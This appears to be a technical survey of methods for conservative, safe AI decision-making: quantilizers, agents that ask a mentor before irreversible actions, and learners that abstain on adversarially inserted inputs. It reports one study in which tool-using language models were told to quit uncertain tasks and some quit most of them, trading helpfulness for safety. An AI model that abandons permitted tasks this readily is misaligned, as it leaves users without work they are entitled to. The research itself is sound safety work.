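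Suppose a system labels unchanged images correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects any image that an attacker has changed by at most ε. We can use this system to build a classifier that never rejects an image. Given an image, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 until it finds one that the original system accepts, then returns the label the system gives that one.

This works for any attack of size up to ε/2. The search always finds an accepted image, because the system accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the attacked image. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the attacked image, so it is within ε of the original, where the system never gives a wrong label. A detector that withstands changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel therefore yields a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4.

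The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr used the proof to check published claims about 13 detectors. For most of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, which suggests that the claims were too optimistic.

This argument applies only partly to conservative concepts. The proof works only if the system accepts nearly all unchanged inputs, as a useful image classifier must. A system that makes burritos could reject 90% of good burritos and still find one to make, but the classifier built from it would be guaranteed to work on only the other 10%. Tramèr's result also covers only small changes to existing inputs, whereas an optimizer may build something from scratch. The result still counts against the idea that a system can accept almost everything normal and reliably reject everything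 strange without solving most of the original problem.

### Limiting the search

Another approach keeps the concept unchanged but limits how hard the optimizer searches. Taylor and colleagues discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a system stop at the first plan that is good enough. This only helps if the system generates modest plans first. A system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% certainty might first generate a plan to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the standard.

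Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative in 2015, called a quantilizer. It starts with a probability distribution over actions that its designers believe is fairly safe, such as one describing what a human worker would do. The quantilizer ranks actions by how well they are expected to achieve the goal and keeps the best ones that together make up a share q of this base distribution, such as the top 1%. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

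This puts a limit on harm that the designers never thought of. The quantilizer chooses no action with more than 1/q times its base probability. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

If a human cook makes a poisoned burrito once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 1% makes one at most once in 10,000 times. A system that always picks the highest-ranked burrito might make a poisoned one every time. Best-of-n is similarly limited, since it can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of n. For n = 100 this gives the same guarantee as q = 1%, but for n = 60,000 the guarantee is 600 times weaker.

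The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to every candidate in the accepted set of 100,000 good candidates and 1,000 bad ones. The top 1% contains 1,010 candidates, so if all the bad ones rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks a bad one 99% of the time. Setting q to 50% lowers this to 2%, but the system then does little better at its task than choosing at random.

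Taylor and colleagues say that quantilizing is the best strategy if hidden harm is spread across actions in the worst possible way, provided that an average action does little harm. They consider the choice of base distribution the main problem. A random draw from it must be safe, and the top 1% of draws must be likely to solve the task. Human behaviour probably meets both conditions for making a burrito. For a cure that only one plan in a billion would produce, the top fraction q would have to be about one in a billion, and the guarantee would allow a billion times the harm of the base distribution.

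The limit also weakens if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 10% at each of five steps, the probability of a harmful sequence can rise by a factor of 100,000 (10⁵). Quantilizing whole plans limits the factor to 10, but the designers then need a base distribution over whole plans, including plans for situations where nobody has yet observed how humans act.

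## Asking a mentor before an irreversible action

A quantilizer needs a description of human behaviour before it starts. An agent can instead ask for help while it acts, deciding alone in familiar situations and deferring in unfamiliar ones to a mentor, a trusted human or policy that shows what it would do. Asking matters most when nobody can undo a wrong action, because the agent then can't learn by trial and error.

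### When one mistake is final

Most guarantees for online learning limit the learner's regret relative to some reference strategy. The goal is usually for the average regret per step to approach zero over time, even if the total keeps growing. That is good enough for a program that chooses advertisements, since it can make up for a bad choice later. But if each step carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the average loss is only 0.001 per step, while the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To survive them with 99% probability, the learner must keep the risk to about one in 100,000 per step.

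*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In the first, action a earns the agent a reward of 1, and action b puts it in a state where it earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In the second, the effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't avoid the trap in both. Most earlier guarantees assume that there are no traps or that the agent starts afresh after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

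An agent with a mentor can solve this problem by asking one question. In a rich environment, however, almost every decision is new, so the agent has to work out which ones to ask about.

### Copying the mentor in similar cases

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent that runs for T steps. On each step it sees an input x and either chooses an action y or queries the mentor, in which case it takes the mentor's action. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, provided none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the probability of surviving the whole run, and the agent's regret is

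R = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

If the mentor would survive with probability 98% and the agent survives with probability 95%, the regret is 0.03. Plaut and colleagues want this total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

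The agent never observes a payoff, because people see whether a disaster happened but not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, and it needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

An action the mentor took in one situation is probably almost as safe in a similar one. If the mentor ran the machine with the glued joint at a temperature of 0.30, copying that decision at 0.31 changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01L. The constant L limits how quickly a copied action can become unsafe as the situation changes.

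### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone isn't enough to avoid catastrophe if the agent rarely asks the mentor for help. For any algorithm whose query rate approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

The proof divides the inputs, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a small risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle, where f is the number of sections. Because both actions are safe at the edges, a learner can't infer the safe action in one section from the safe action in the next.

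Suppose the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, L is 1, and there are about 31,600 sections. The agent learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others, so it takes about 484,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of only about eight in a million, but together they reduce the agent's chance of surviving the run to about 2%.

The number of sections can't be too large or too small. With a million sections, each mistake would be so harmless that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. With fewer than 1,000, the agent could ask about every section. The proof works because there is always a suitable number in between when the query rate approaches zero.

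### An algorithm that asks when the case is unfamiliar

The mentor in this proof may follow any pattern of safe actions, however complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming instead that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth, meaning that the adversary can't concentrate them on a very small region.

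Their algorithm combines two rules. The first is a version of Hedge, a standard method that gives every candidate policy a weight. On randomly chosen steps, the agent queries the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. On other steps, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends. Under the second rule, the agent takes that action only if the mentor has taken the same action for a sufficiently similar input. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

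Hedge keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the risk from each one. If one number describes each input, the theory allows roughly T^(1/3) mistakes over T steps, each adding a risk of at most about L/T^(2/3). Over a million steps with L = 1, that is 100 mistakes with a risk of one in 10,000 each, or 1% in total. The agent asks the mentor about T^(5/6) = 100,000 questions. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, but they show why the total risk can shrink as the run gets longer.

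The similarity check also helps with the brittle glue, where all the surviving thresholds give the same wrong answer. If the coldest temperature at which the mentor has run the machine is 0.2, an agent considering 0.05 is 0.15 from the nearest precedent, so it asks the mentor.

The check doesn't rely on the class of policies, so the limit on the risk from a single mistake holds even if the mentor's policy lies outside that class, but the limit on the number of mistakes no longer does. If the agent were wrong on 100,000 of a million steps, at the same risk of one in 10,000 each, its chance of survival would be about one in 22,000. Local generalization is also essential. If any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent must avoid every mistake, as in KWIK learning, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

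### When actions change what happens next

In this first model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs. But a robot's actions affect which situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no restarts. The agent must earn a high reward as well as survive.

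The result comes from three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The first takes an ordinary online algorithm, designed to receive the right answer after every step, and gives it the answer on only a random share of steps. An algorithm that would make at most ten mistakes with full feedback makes at most 1,000 on average if it receives 1% of the answers.

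The second reduction adds the similarity check, which turns this algorithm into one that avoids catastrophe. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged. The algorithm's safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so "catastrophe" can also mean reaching a worse state than the mentor's action would have led to. If the guarantee limits the total risk over T steps to R, and the agent can earn at most 1 per step, its reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)R. With a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, the shortfall is at most about 10.

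The benchmark is the reward the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same starting point. This is much stricter than judging the agent from its current state, as the guarantee for R-max does. A robot that has driven off a cliff can still meet the R-max guarantee, but it falls short of this benchmark because its mentor is still on the road earning rewards.

The algorithm needs either a policy class with finite Littlestone dimension or smooth transitions between states. A fully predictable machine with continuous states doesn't have smooth transitions, because each action leads to exactly one next state. The algorithm would then need the stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, which even the class of simple thresholds fails.

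### Assuming the worst plausible world

An agent can also decide when to be careful by considering which worlds it might be in. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a countable list of world-models, each a complete account of how observations and rewards follow from actions. It gives each model a prior probability and updates these with Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a number β, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them:

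π^β = the policy π that maximizes the minimum of V_ν(π) over the models ν in the top set

Here V_ν(π) is the expected future reward of π if ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, and β is 0.95. The agent considers the first two. If plan A is worth 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other, while plan B is worth 0.6 and 0.5, it prefers B. With β = 0.97, it must also consider the third. If both plans are worth 0 there and no other plan is available, the agent defers to the mentor.

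The agent also defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better. On each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero.

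Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. For any event E that a program can detect within certain limits on time and memory, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes E for the first time. Nobody has to specify E in advance. The probability that the agent respects this precedent throughout its life is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c depends on E.

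The proof uses a second model that makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the second model's probability stays a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the second model is always among those the agent considers, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers another action or defers to the mentor.

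β may need to be extremely close to 1. If the true model has a prior probability of 2^(−20) and its twin is 2^10 times less probable, the agent can ignore only about nine trillionths of its total belief for a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that the agent starts with more evidence. If this raised the true model's probability to a half, the agent could ignore about five millionths.

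This agent is the most general of those that ask a mentor, because its list of world-models can include every computable one. Assuming that the truth is on the list then excludes very little. But nobody can compute the agent's beliefs for a list that long, and a practical approximation might leave out the true model or its twin. The performance guarantees also don't cover how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how many questions it asks on the way.

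The agent can learn to act better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. The mentor has taken both actions, so the agent's caution doesn't stop it from favouring the better one.

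### Delegation and demonstrations

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning also uses Bayesian beliefs, but over a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor, Kosoy's name for the mentor. The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor would sometimes take that action. Otherwise, the agent outputs ⊥, and the advisor acts instead. This rule resembles KWIK's enumeration algorithm.

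The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state. Even if the advisor is otherwise mediocre, the agent can become nearly optimal. The number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, which is about 32 for a horizon of about a million steps. That figure leaves out other factors, including N^1.5 for N hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses alone would multiply it by 1,000. The analysis also requires finite numbers of states and actions.

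Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues developed a forerunner of these methods, in which a KWIK-style agent learns from demonstrations. A teacher shows the agent how to do a task after the agent has done it worse than the teacher would. Demonstrations make some classes learnable that are hopeless for a pure KWIK learner, such as conjunctions of many conditions, because each successful demonstration can rule out several unnecessary conditions. But the agent may have to fail before it gets a demonstration, which is acceptable only if it can recover.

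### When similarity misleads

Plaut and colleagues discuss two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot, which usually carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, local generalization could fail for a description that only records the spot's size. They reply that a better description would place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to construct this description, but it does need some way to measure distances between cases in it.

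Much of the difficulty then lies in measuring distance. The theory assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs. Open-set detectors are far from perfect. If a detector's features don't capture the needle in a teddy bear, the dangerous bear is measured as close to a safe one, and the agent doesn't ask the mentor.

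A sharp boundary can also satisfy the assumption with a very large L. The agent doesn't have to know L, but its risk grows in proportion to L. In the example with a million steps and a total risk of about 1%, raising L from 1 to 1,000 makes the bound on the risk useless. Bringing the bound back to 1% would take about 10^15 steps, again ignoring constants.

### A mentor who errs or cannot judge

The agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the mentor and an agent that matches it each have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance of surviving a million steps, the mentor's risk must be about 1 in 100 million per step. In their first paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding an application if no sufficiently safe mentor exists.

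A mistake by the mentor can also weaken Cohen and Hutter's guarantee permanently. If the mentor causes E once and rewards continue, the twin model's prediction of zero reward is wrong, so the agent discards that model. Because E now has a precedent, the theorem no longer protects against it.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies how a learner can learn to correct each expert's answers while deciding which answers are worth requesting. The guarantee limits the learner's regret, including regret from errors it makes while learning the corrections. This is useful when errors are recoverable, but a single wrong correction could still be fatal.

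Mentors may also face cases they can't judge. In all these models, the agent asks what the mentor would do, which is often easier for the mentor to answer than whether the agent's plan is safe. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions by accident. But the mentor may have no good action to show for a task that no human knows how to do, such as finding a new cure.

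### How many questions a long run needs

In the 2025 extension, the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions used to describe a state. The share of steps with a query therefore falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out all other factors, so it shows only how quickly the requirement grows.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a query in a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
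|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. With ten dimensions, the mentor would have to make the decisions for about 15 of those hours, and ten dimensions is very few for a car with cameras. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve on constant supervision when there are many dimensions, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of queries, since the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space.

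These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent may stay within a small, familiar part of its environment. Still, supervision on this scale would be hard to provide for many agents at once. This is one reason *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can decline to act but has no mentor.

### Experiments with asking for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested the idea in CoinRun, the platform game in which the coin is moved after training. The mentor was a second agent trained on the changed levels. They first let the original agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. It got the coin more often than when it never asked, but it mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and missed the coin, which would be too late in a setting with irreversible actions.

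Trinh and colleagues then used a detector for unusual observations, which did better. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the best version of this detector, and clearly better than asking when the agent was unsure. They suspect that random questions helped because some came early in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the changed levels to decide when to ask. One received the game's images and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the original agent's internal features. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the original agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent can't detect when the coin is in an unusual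 place.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a much larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. In ten environments, a controller trained with access to the test conditions and the expert did substantially better than the practical methods, so better rules for when to ask exist, but current methods don't find them. The experts were programs, and each question carried a fixed penalty, so the results provide little evidence about asking humans who are tired or mistaken.

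*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler approach with language models that use tools such as banking apps and smart locks. The researchers gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

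Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit 12% and rose from 1.78 to 2.11, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. These models are now old. Another language model assigned the scores, and most models scored only about 1 for helpfulness even without the option to quit, so quitting could not lower their helpfulness much. Quitting also ended the task without an answer from anyone, so the models could not learn what they should have done.

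## Abstaining when an adversary inserts inputs

Every ⊥ counts against a KWIK learner, including those that an adversary forces by picking awkward inputs. Since 2020, several researchers have studied a more lenient rule that lets the learner abstain as often as it likes on strange inputs but only rarely on normal ones. Wrong answers still count against it on both kinds of input.

### Labelled training data and arbitrary test inputs

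*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced the offline version, PQ learning. P is the distribution of the training inputs, and Q is the distribution of the test inputs, which can be anything. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled ones from Q, then outputs a rule h and a set of inputs on which it will answer. With high probability, the sum of its error rate on Q and its abstention rate on P must be at most ε.

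The definition doesn't limit abstentions on Q, because a learner that has never seen anything like Q may have to abstain on all of it. But the abstention rate on Q can't exceed the rate on P by more than the share of inputs that differ. If the learner abstains on 2% of normal inputs and an adversary replaces 10% of them, it abstains on at most 12% of the resulting inputs.

The learner has to see the test inputs before it decides where to abstain. Almost any classifier gets some inputs wrong, and an adversary who finds one can submit it thousands of times. Each copy looks normal, so the learner can detect the attack only from the number of copies. Suppose the true rule accepts one interval on a line, and all the training inputs lie outside it. The interval then lies inside a single gap between neighbouring training inputs. If the learner abstains in every gap that contains more than k test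 inputs and predicts "no" everywhere else, it makes at most k errors.

Goldwasser and colleagues' general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains h on the labelled data. It then searches the hypothesis class for a rule that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again, until no such rule is left.

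The true rule also agrees with h on every training input. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the test inputs, the search would have found the true rule and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Because the algorithm never rejects a training input, it seldom rejects new inputs from P.

The consistent selective strategy abstains wherever any surviving rules disagree, which can leave it with no coverage. Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few test inputs. It makes some errors as a result, but its coverage of normal inputs approaches 100% for every class with finite VC dimension.

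Learning to abstain in this setting takes much more data than ordinary learning. With VC dimension d and n examples, the learner's error and abstention rates fall roughly as √(d/n), while an ordinary learner's error rate falls as d/n. Reaching 1% with d = 1 therefore takes about 10,000 examples instead of 100. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. For intervals, their explicit bound requires about 80,000 labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the learner rejects at most 5% of P and errs on at most 10% of Q.

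The guarantee also weakens quickly if the true rule lies outside the class. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee a rate of errors and abstentions below about √η. If η is 1%, that rate could be around 10%.

Goldwasser and colleagues ran a small experiment with a classifier for handwritten lower-case letters. In one test they included many copies of letters the classifier had misread, and in another they mixed in capital letters. A simple version of their method rejected mainly the copies and the capitals, and was accurate on the rest. They warn against using PQ learning where the training data underrepresent some group of people, because the learner would abstain mostly on members of that group.

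### Rejecting the whole test set

In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner either accepts or rejects the entire test set. It must accept if the test inputs come from the training distribution. If it accepts, its rule must have an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that this problem is as hard as judging inputs one by one, though it seems much easier, for algorithms that must work with every training distribution. An efficient algorithm for either problem yields an efficient algorithm for the other.

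Surprisingly, a learner that accepts or rejects whole sets of inputs can be used to test single inputs. Suppose it tends to accept sets of m training inputs and reject sets of m test inputs. If we replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time, its probability of accepting must fall, and at least one of the m replacements must account for about 1/m of the fall. That replacement gives a test for single inputs that is slightly better than chance.

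Klivans and colleagues combine many of these weak tests to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions the original learner accepts, so its rule is reliable there. In others nearly all the inputs come from the test set, so the new learner abstains. The remaining regions contain hardly any test inputs, so errors there make little difference.

The equivalence also means that known hardness results for PQ learning apply to whole-set rejection. For linear classifiers, the problem is at least as hard as learning rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or …", for which nobody had an efficient algorithm when the paper appeared. But Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for linear classifiers by letting it choose inputs and request their labels before it sees the test set.

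### Normal and inserted inputs in one stream

Many systems must answer each input as it arrives and have no clean training set. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies this online version. At the start, the adversary fixes a true rule from the hypothesis class and a distribution of normal inputs. In each round, it either allows a normal input to be drawn from that distribution or inserts any input it likes. The learner answers or outputs ⊥, then sees the correct label, but it never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Its total error is the number of wrong answers on all inputs plus the number of abstentions on normal ones.

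The lower bounds for KWIK learning come from adversaries who keep presenting inputs on which the rules still consistent with the data disagree. In this setting, the learner is not penalized for abstaining on inserted inputs. In the glued-joint example, the learner can output ⊥ throughout the gap between the hottest success and the coldest failure. The i-th normal input falls in that gap with probability at most 2/i, by the same argument as in selective classification. Inserted inputs can only narrow the gap, because they come with correct labels. Over a million normal inputs, the learner makes no mistakes and abstains on at most about 28 of them on average, even though this class has no finite KWIK bound.

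Other classes require some guessing. If a learner abstained on every disagreement about the lock that opens for a single code, it would abstain on every new code, even the normal ones. Predicting "it stays shut" instead would risk only one mistake. A good learner should therefore guess when it would learn a lot from a mistake and abstain otherwise.

### Measuring how much is left to learn

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, turn this principle into an algorithm. Suppose first that the learner knows the distribution of normal inputs. For a version space V, let ρₖ be the probability that V shatters k fresh normal inputs, meaning that its rules can label them in every possible way. The remaining uncertainty is

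Θ(V) = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d

where d is the VC dimension, β is a number the designer chooses, and ρ₀ is 1 as long as any rule survives. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1.

For each new input, the learner computes Θ for the surviving rules that answer "yes" and again for those that answer "no". If both values are more than three-quarters of the current Θ, it outputs ⊥. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value. If that prediction is wrong, only the rules with the smaller value survive, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. The learner therefore makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) wrong predictions.

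With the lock, the answer "it opens" would leave only one rule and reduce Θ from about 1 + β to 1, so the learner predicts "it stays shut" from the start. With a threshold, Θ is 1 + βg, where g is the probability that a normal input falls in the gap. The learner guesses inside the gap when g is above 1/β and abstains only when g is smaller.

The learner rarely abstains on normal inputs. It abstains only when either label would leave most of the uncertainty in place, which requires V to shatter the new input together with unusually many sets of normal inputs. A typical normal input can't meet this condition, because Θ already includes those larger sets with β times the weight. So the probability of abstaining on a normal input is at most 2/β.

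Over a million rounds with d = 10 and β = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and is expected to abstain needlessly at most twice. The limit on mistakes holds in every run, even if the adversary reacts to the learner's answers. Goel and colleagues' earlier algorithm handled each k separately, so its limit on mistakes grew with d² instead of d. Unlike a KWIK learner, the new learner doesn't need the correct label after it abstains, because it updates the version space only after mistakes.

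### When the learner doesn't know what is normal

In practice the learner rarely knows the distribution of normal inputs, and it can't estimate it from past inputs because the adversary can insert many copies of a single input. Blanchard and colleagues therefore count sets of past inputs. A set counts if, for every way of labeling its members, some rule fits those labels and the labels of all the other past inputs. A set of k inputs has weight β^k, where β is now a small number, and the learner applies the same three-quarters test to the total weight.

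After the four glue tests at 0.2, 0.35, 0.7 and 0.9, the empty set adds 1 to the total and the single-point sets {0.35} and {0.7} add β each, which gives 1 + 2β. A new test at 0.5 would leave this total unchanged whatever its result, so the learner abstains. For the lock, the empty set again adds 1 and each of the n failed codes adds β, which gives 1 + nβ. If the next code opened the lock, the total would drop to 1 + β. With β = 0.001, this learner abstains on the first 335 codes and then predicts "it stays shut".

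Needless abstentions are limited because normal inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order. In any history, only about 2d/β inputs would trigger an abstention if they came last, so the i-th normal input is one of them with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Adding up these probabilities over all rounds gives a limit with an extra logarithmic factor, which Blanchard and colleagues remove by giving older inputs more weight.

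Setting β = √(d/T) for T rounds makes the number of mistakes and the expected number of needless abstentions both grow as √(dT). For d = 10 and a million rounds, √(dT) is about 3,200, but large constant factors multiply it. The table shows only the limits on mistakes for d = 10, calculated from Blanchard and colleagues' explicit formulas.

| Rounds | Distribution known | Distribution unknown |
|---|---|---|
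| 10,000 | 320 | 1,800 |
| 1 million | 480 | 21,500 |
| 1 billion | 720 | 695,000 |

Earlier in 2026, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard) gave the first guarantee of this kind for every class with finite VC dimension. Its error bound grows as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

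*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) uses a class of VC dimension 1 to show that no algorithm can improve on √T in general. Each rule in the class accepts the points along one path down a tree. In an example with a million rounds, each point has 1,000 branches below it, and the rounds form 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block shows random branches from one point on the true path, and exactly one of those branches continues the path. One randomly chosen block contains the normal inputs, and the adversary prepares all the others in advance.

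The learner can't identify the normal block. If it predicts "not on the path" for every new branch, it makes about 630 mistakes. If it abstains on new branches until it has seen the right one, about 430 of its abstentions fall in the normal block and are penalized. A learner given the normal distribution could abstain in the other 999 blocks without penalty and would make at most one mistake.

Blanchard and colleagues extend this construction to larger VC dimensions and prove that, for some classes, the expected total is at least √(dT)/1024. For d = 10 and a million rounds, this is only about three errors, so the bound is useful mainly for showing how fast the total must grow, not how large it is.

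The √(dT) guarantee assumes an adversary who plans every insertion in advance. If the insertions depend on earlier normal inputs, reordering those inputs changes the insertions, and the proof no longer works. Blanchard and colleagues give a guarantee for adversaries who react, but only for classes with extra structure. For linear classifiers with p features, it includes a term of about p⁵ ln⁵ T. Even with two features, this term is about 16 million for a run of a million rounds. Because it exceeds the number of rounds, the bound guarantees nothing at that length.

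### Brackets for arbitrary labels

The online results so far assume that some rule in the hypothesis class correctly labels every input, including the inserted ones. Montasser drops this assumption and lets the adversary choose every label. The learner then must not make many more mistakes than the best rule in the class, and must still rarely abstain on normal inputs.

Montasser's method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules where the upper rule outputs "yes" on every input where the lower one does, and possibly on others. For example, the thresholds 0.35 and 0.7 form a bracket around every threshold between them. Each bracket gives a learner that answers where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. When it answers, it agrees with every rule inside the bracket, so it never makes more mistakes than any of them.

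If the learner knows the distribution of normal inputs, it can cover the whole class with narrow brackets. For thresholds and evenly spread temperatures, 1,000 brackets of width 0.001 are enough. The learner picks a bracket on each round using Hedge, the weighting method from Plaut and colleagues' mentor algorithm. Over a million rounds, it makes on average at most about 1,860 more mistakes than the best threshold and abstains needlessly at most 1,000 times.

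If the learner doesn't know the distribution, it divides the run into blocks and builds new brackets at the start of each one. The two rules of a bracket must agree on every past input, so they agree on all the past normal inputs, even though the learner can't tell which those are. If there have been enough normal inputs and the bracket rules have finite VC dimension, the two rules will rarely disagree on a new normal input. The inserted inputs do no harm, because they only add points on which the rules must agree.

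When Montasser balances the two kinds of error, the excess mistakes and the needless abstentions over T rounds both grow as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the class. For a million rounds, that is 10,000 of each. If the true rule is in the class, both grow as √T. The guarantees hold against adversaries who react to the learner, and they cover linear classifiers and neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Some classes with VC dimension 2 need so many brackets that the method gives no useful guarantee. It is still unknown whether a learner can handle reacting adversaries for every class with finite VC dimension.

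An adversary can also make the best rule a very weak standard. For the glue that cracks below 0.1 and fails from 0.5 upwards, suppose 800,000 of a million rounds have normal, evenly spread temperatures, and the adversary inserts 0.05 in the other 200,000. The best threshold is wrong 280,000 times, so a learner that made 290,000 mistakes would still meet the guarantee, even though its data had repeatedly included the joint cracking at 0.05.

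### Running time and real networks

These algorithms show how many errors are unavoidable, but most are far too slow to use. Blanchard and colleagues say computing their measure of uncertainty would typically take time exponential in d. Montasser's method is much faster than earlier ones for linear classifiers, but its running time still grows as n^O(d) for n past inputs and d features. With a million inputs and ten features, n^d is 10^60.

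The guarantee for neural networks is also weak at realistic sizes. For a network with ten inputs and 100 units in its first layer, one term in the limit on needless abstentions is about 4.4 million, ignoring constants. A run would have to be much longer than a million rounds for the guarantee to be informative. The units in most modern networks also don't output just 0 or 1. Both November 2026 papers contain only proofs. The handwritten-letter experiment from 2020 didn't test their algorithms, so it isn't evidence of how they would perform on real data.

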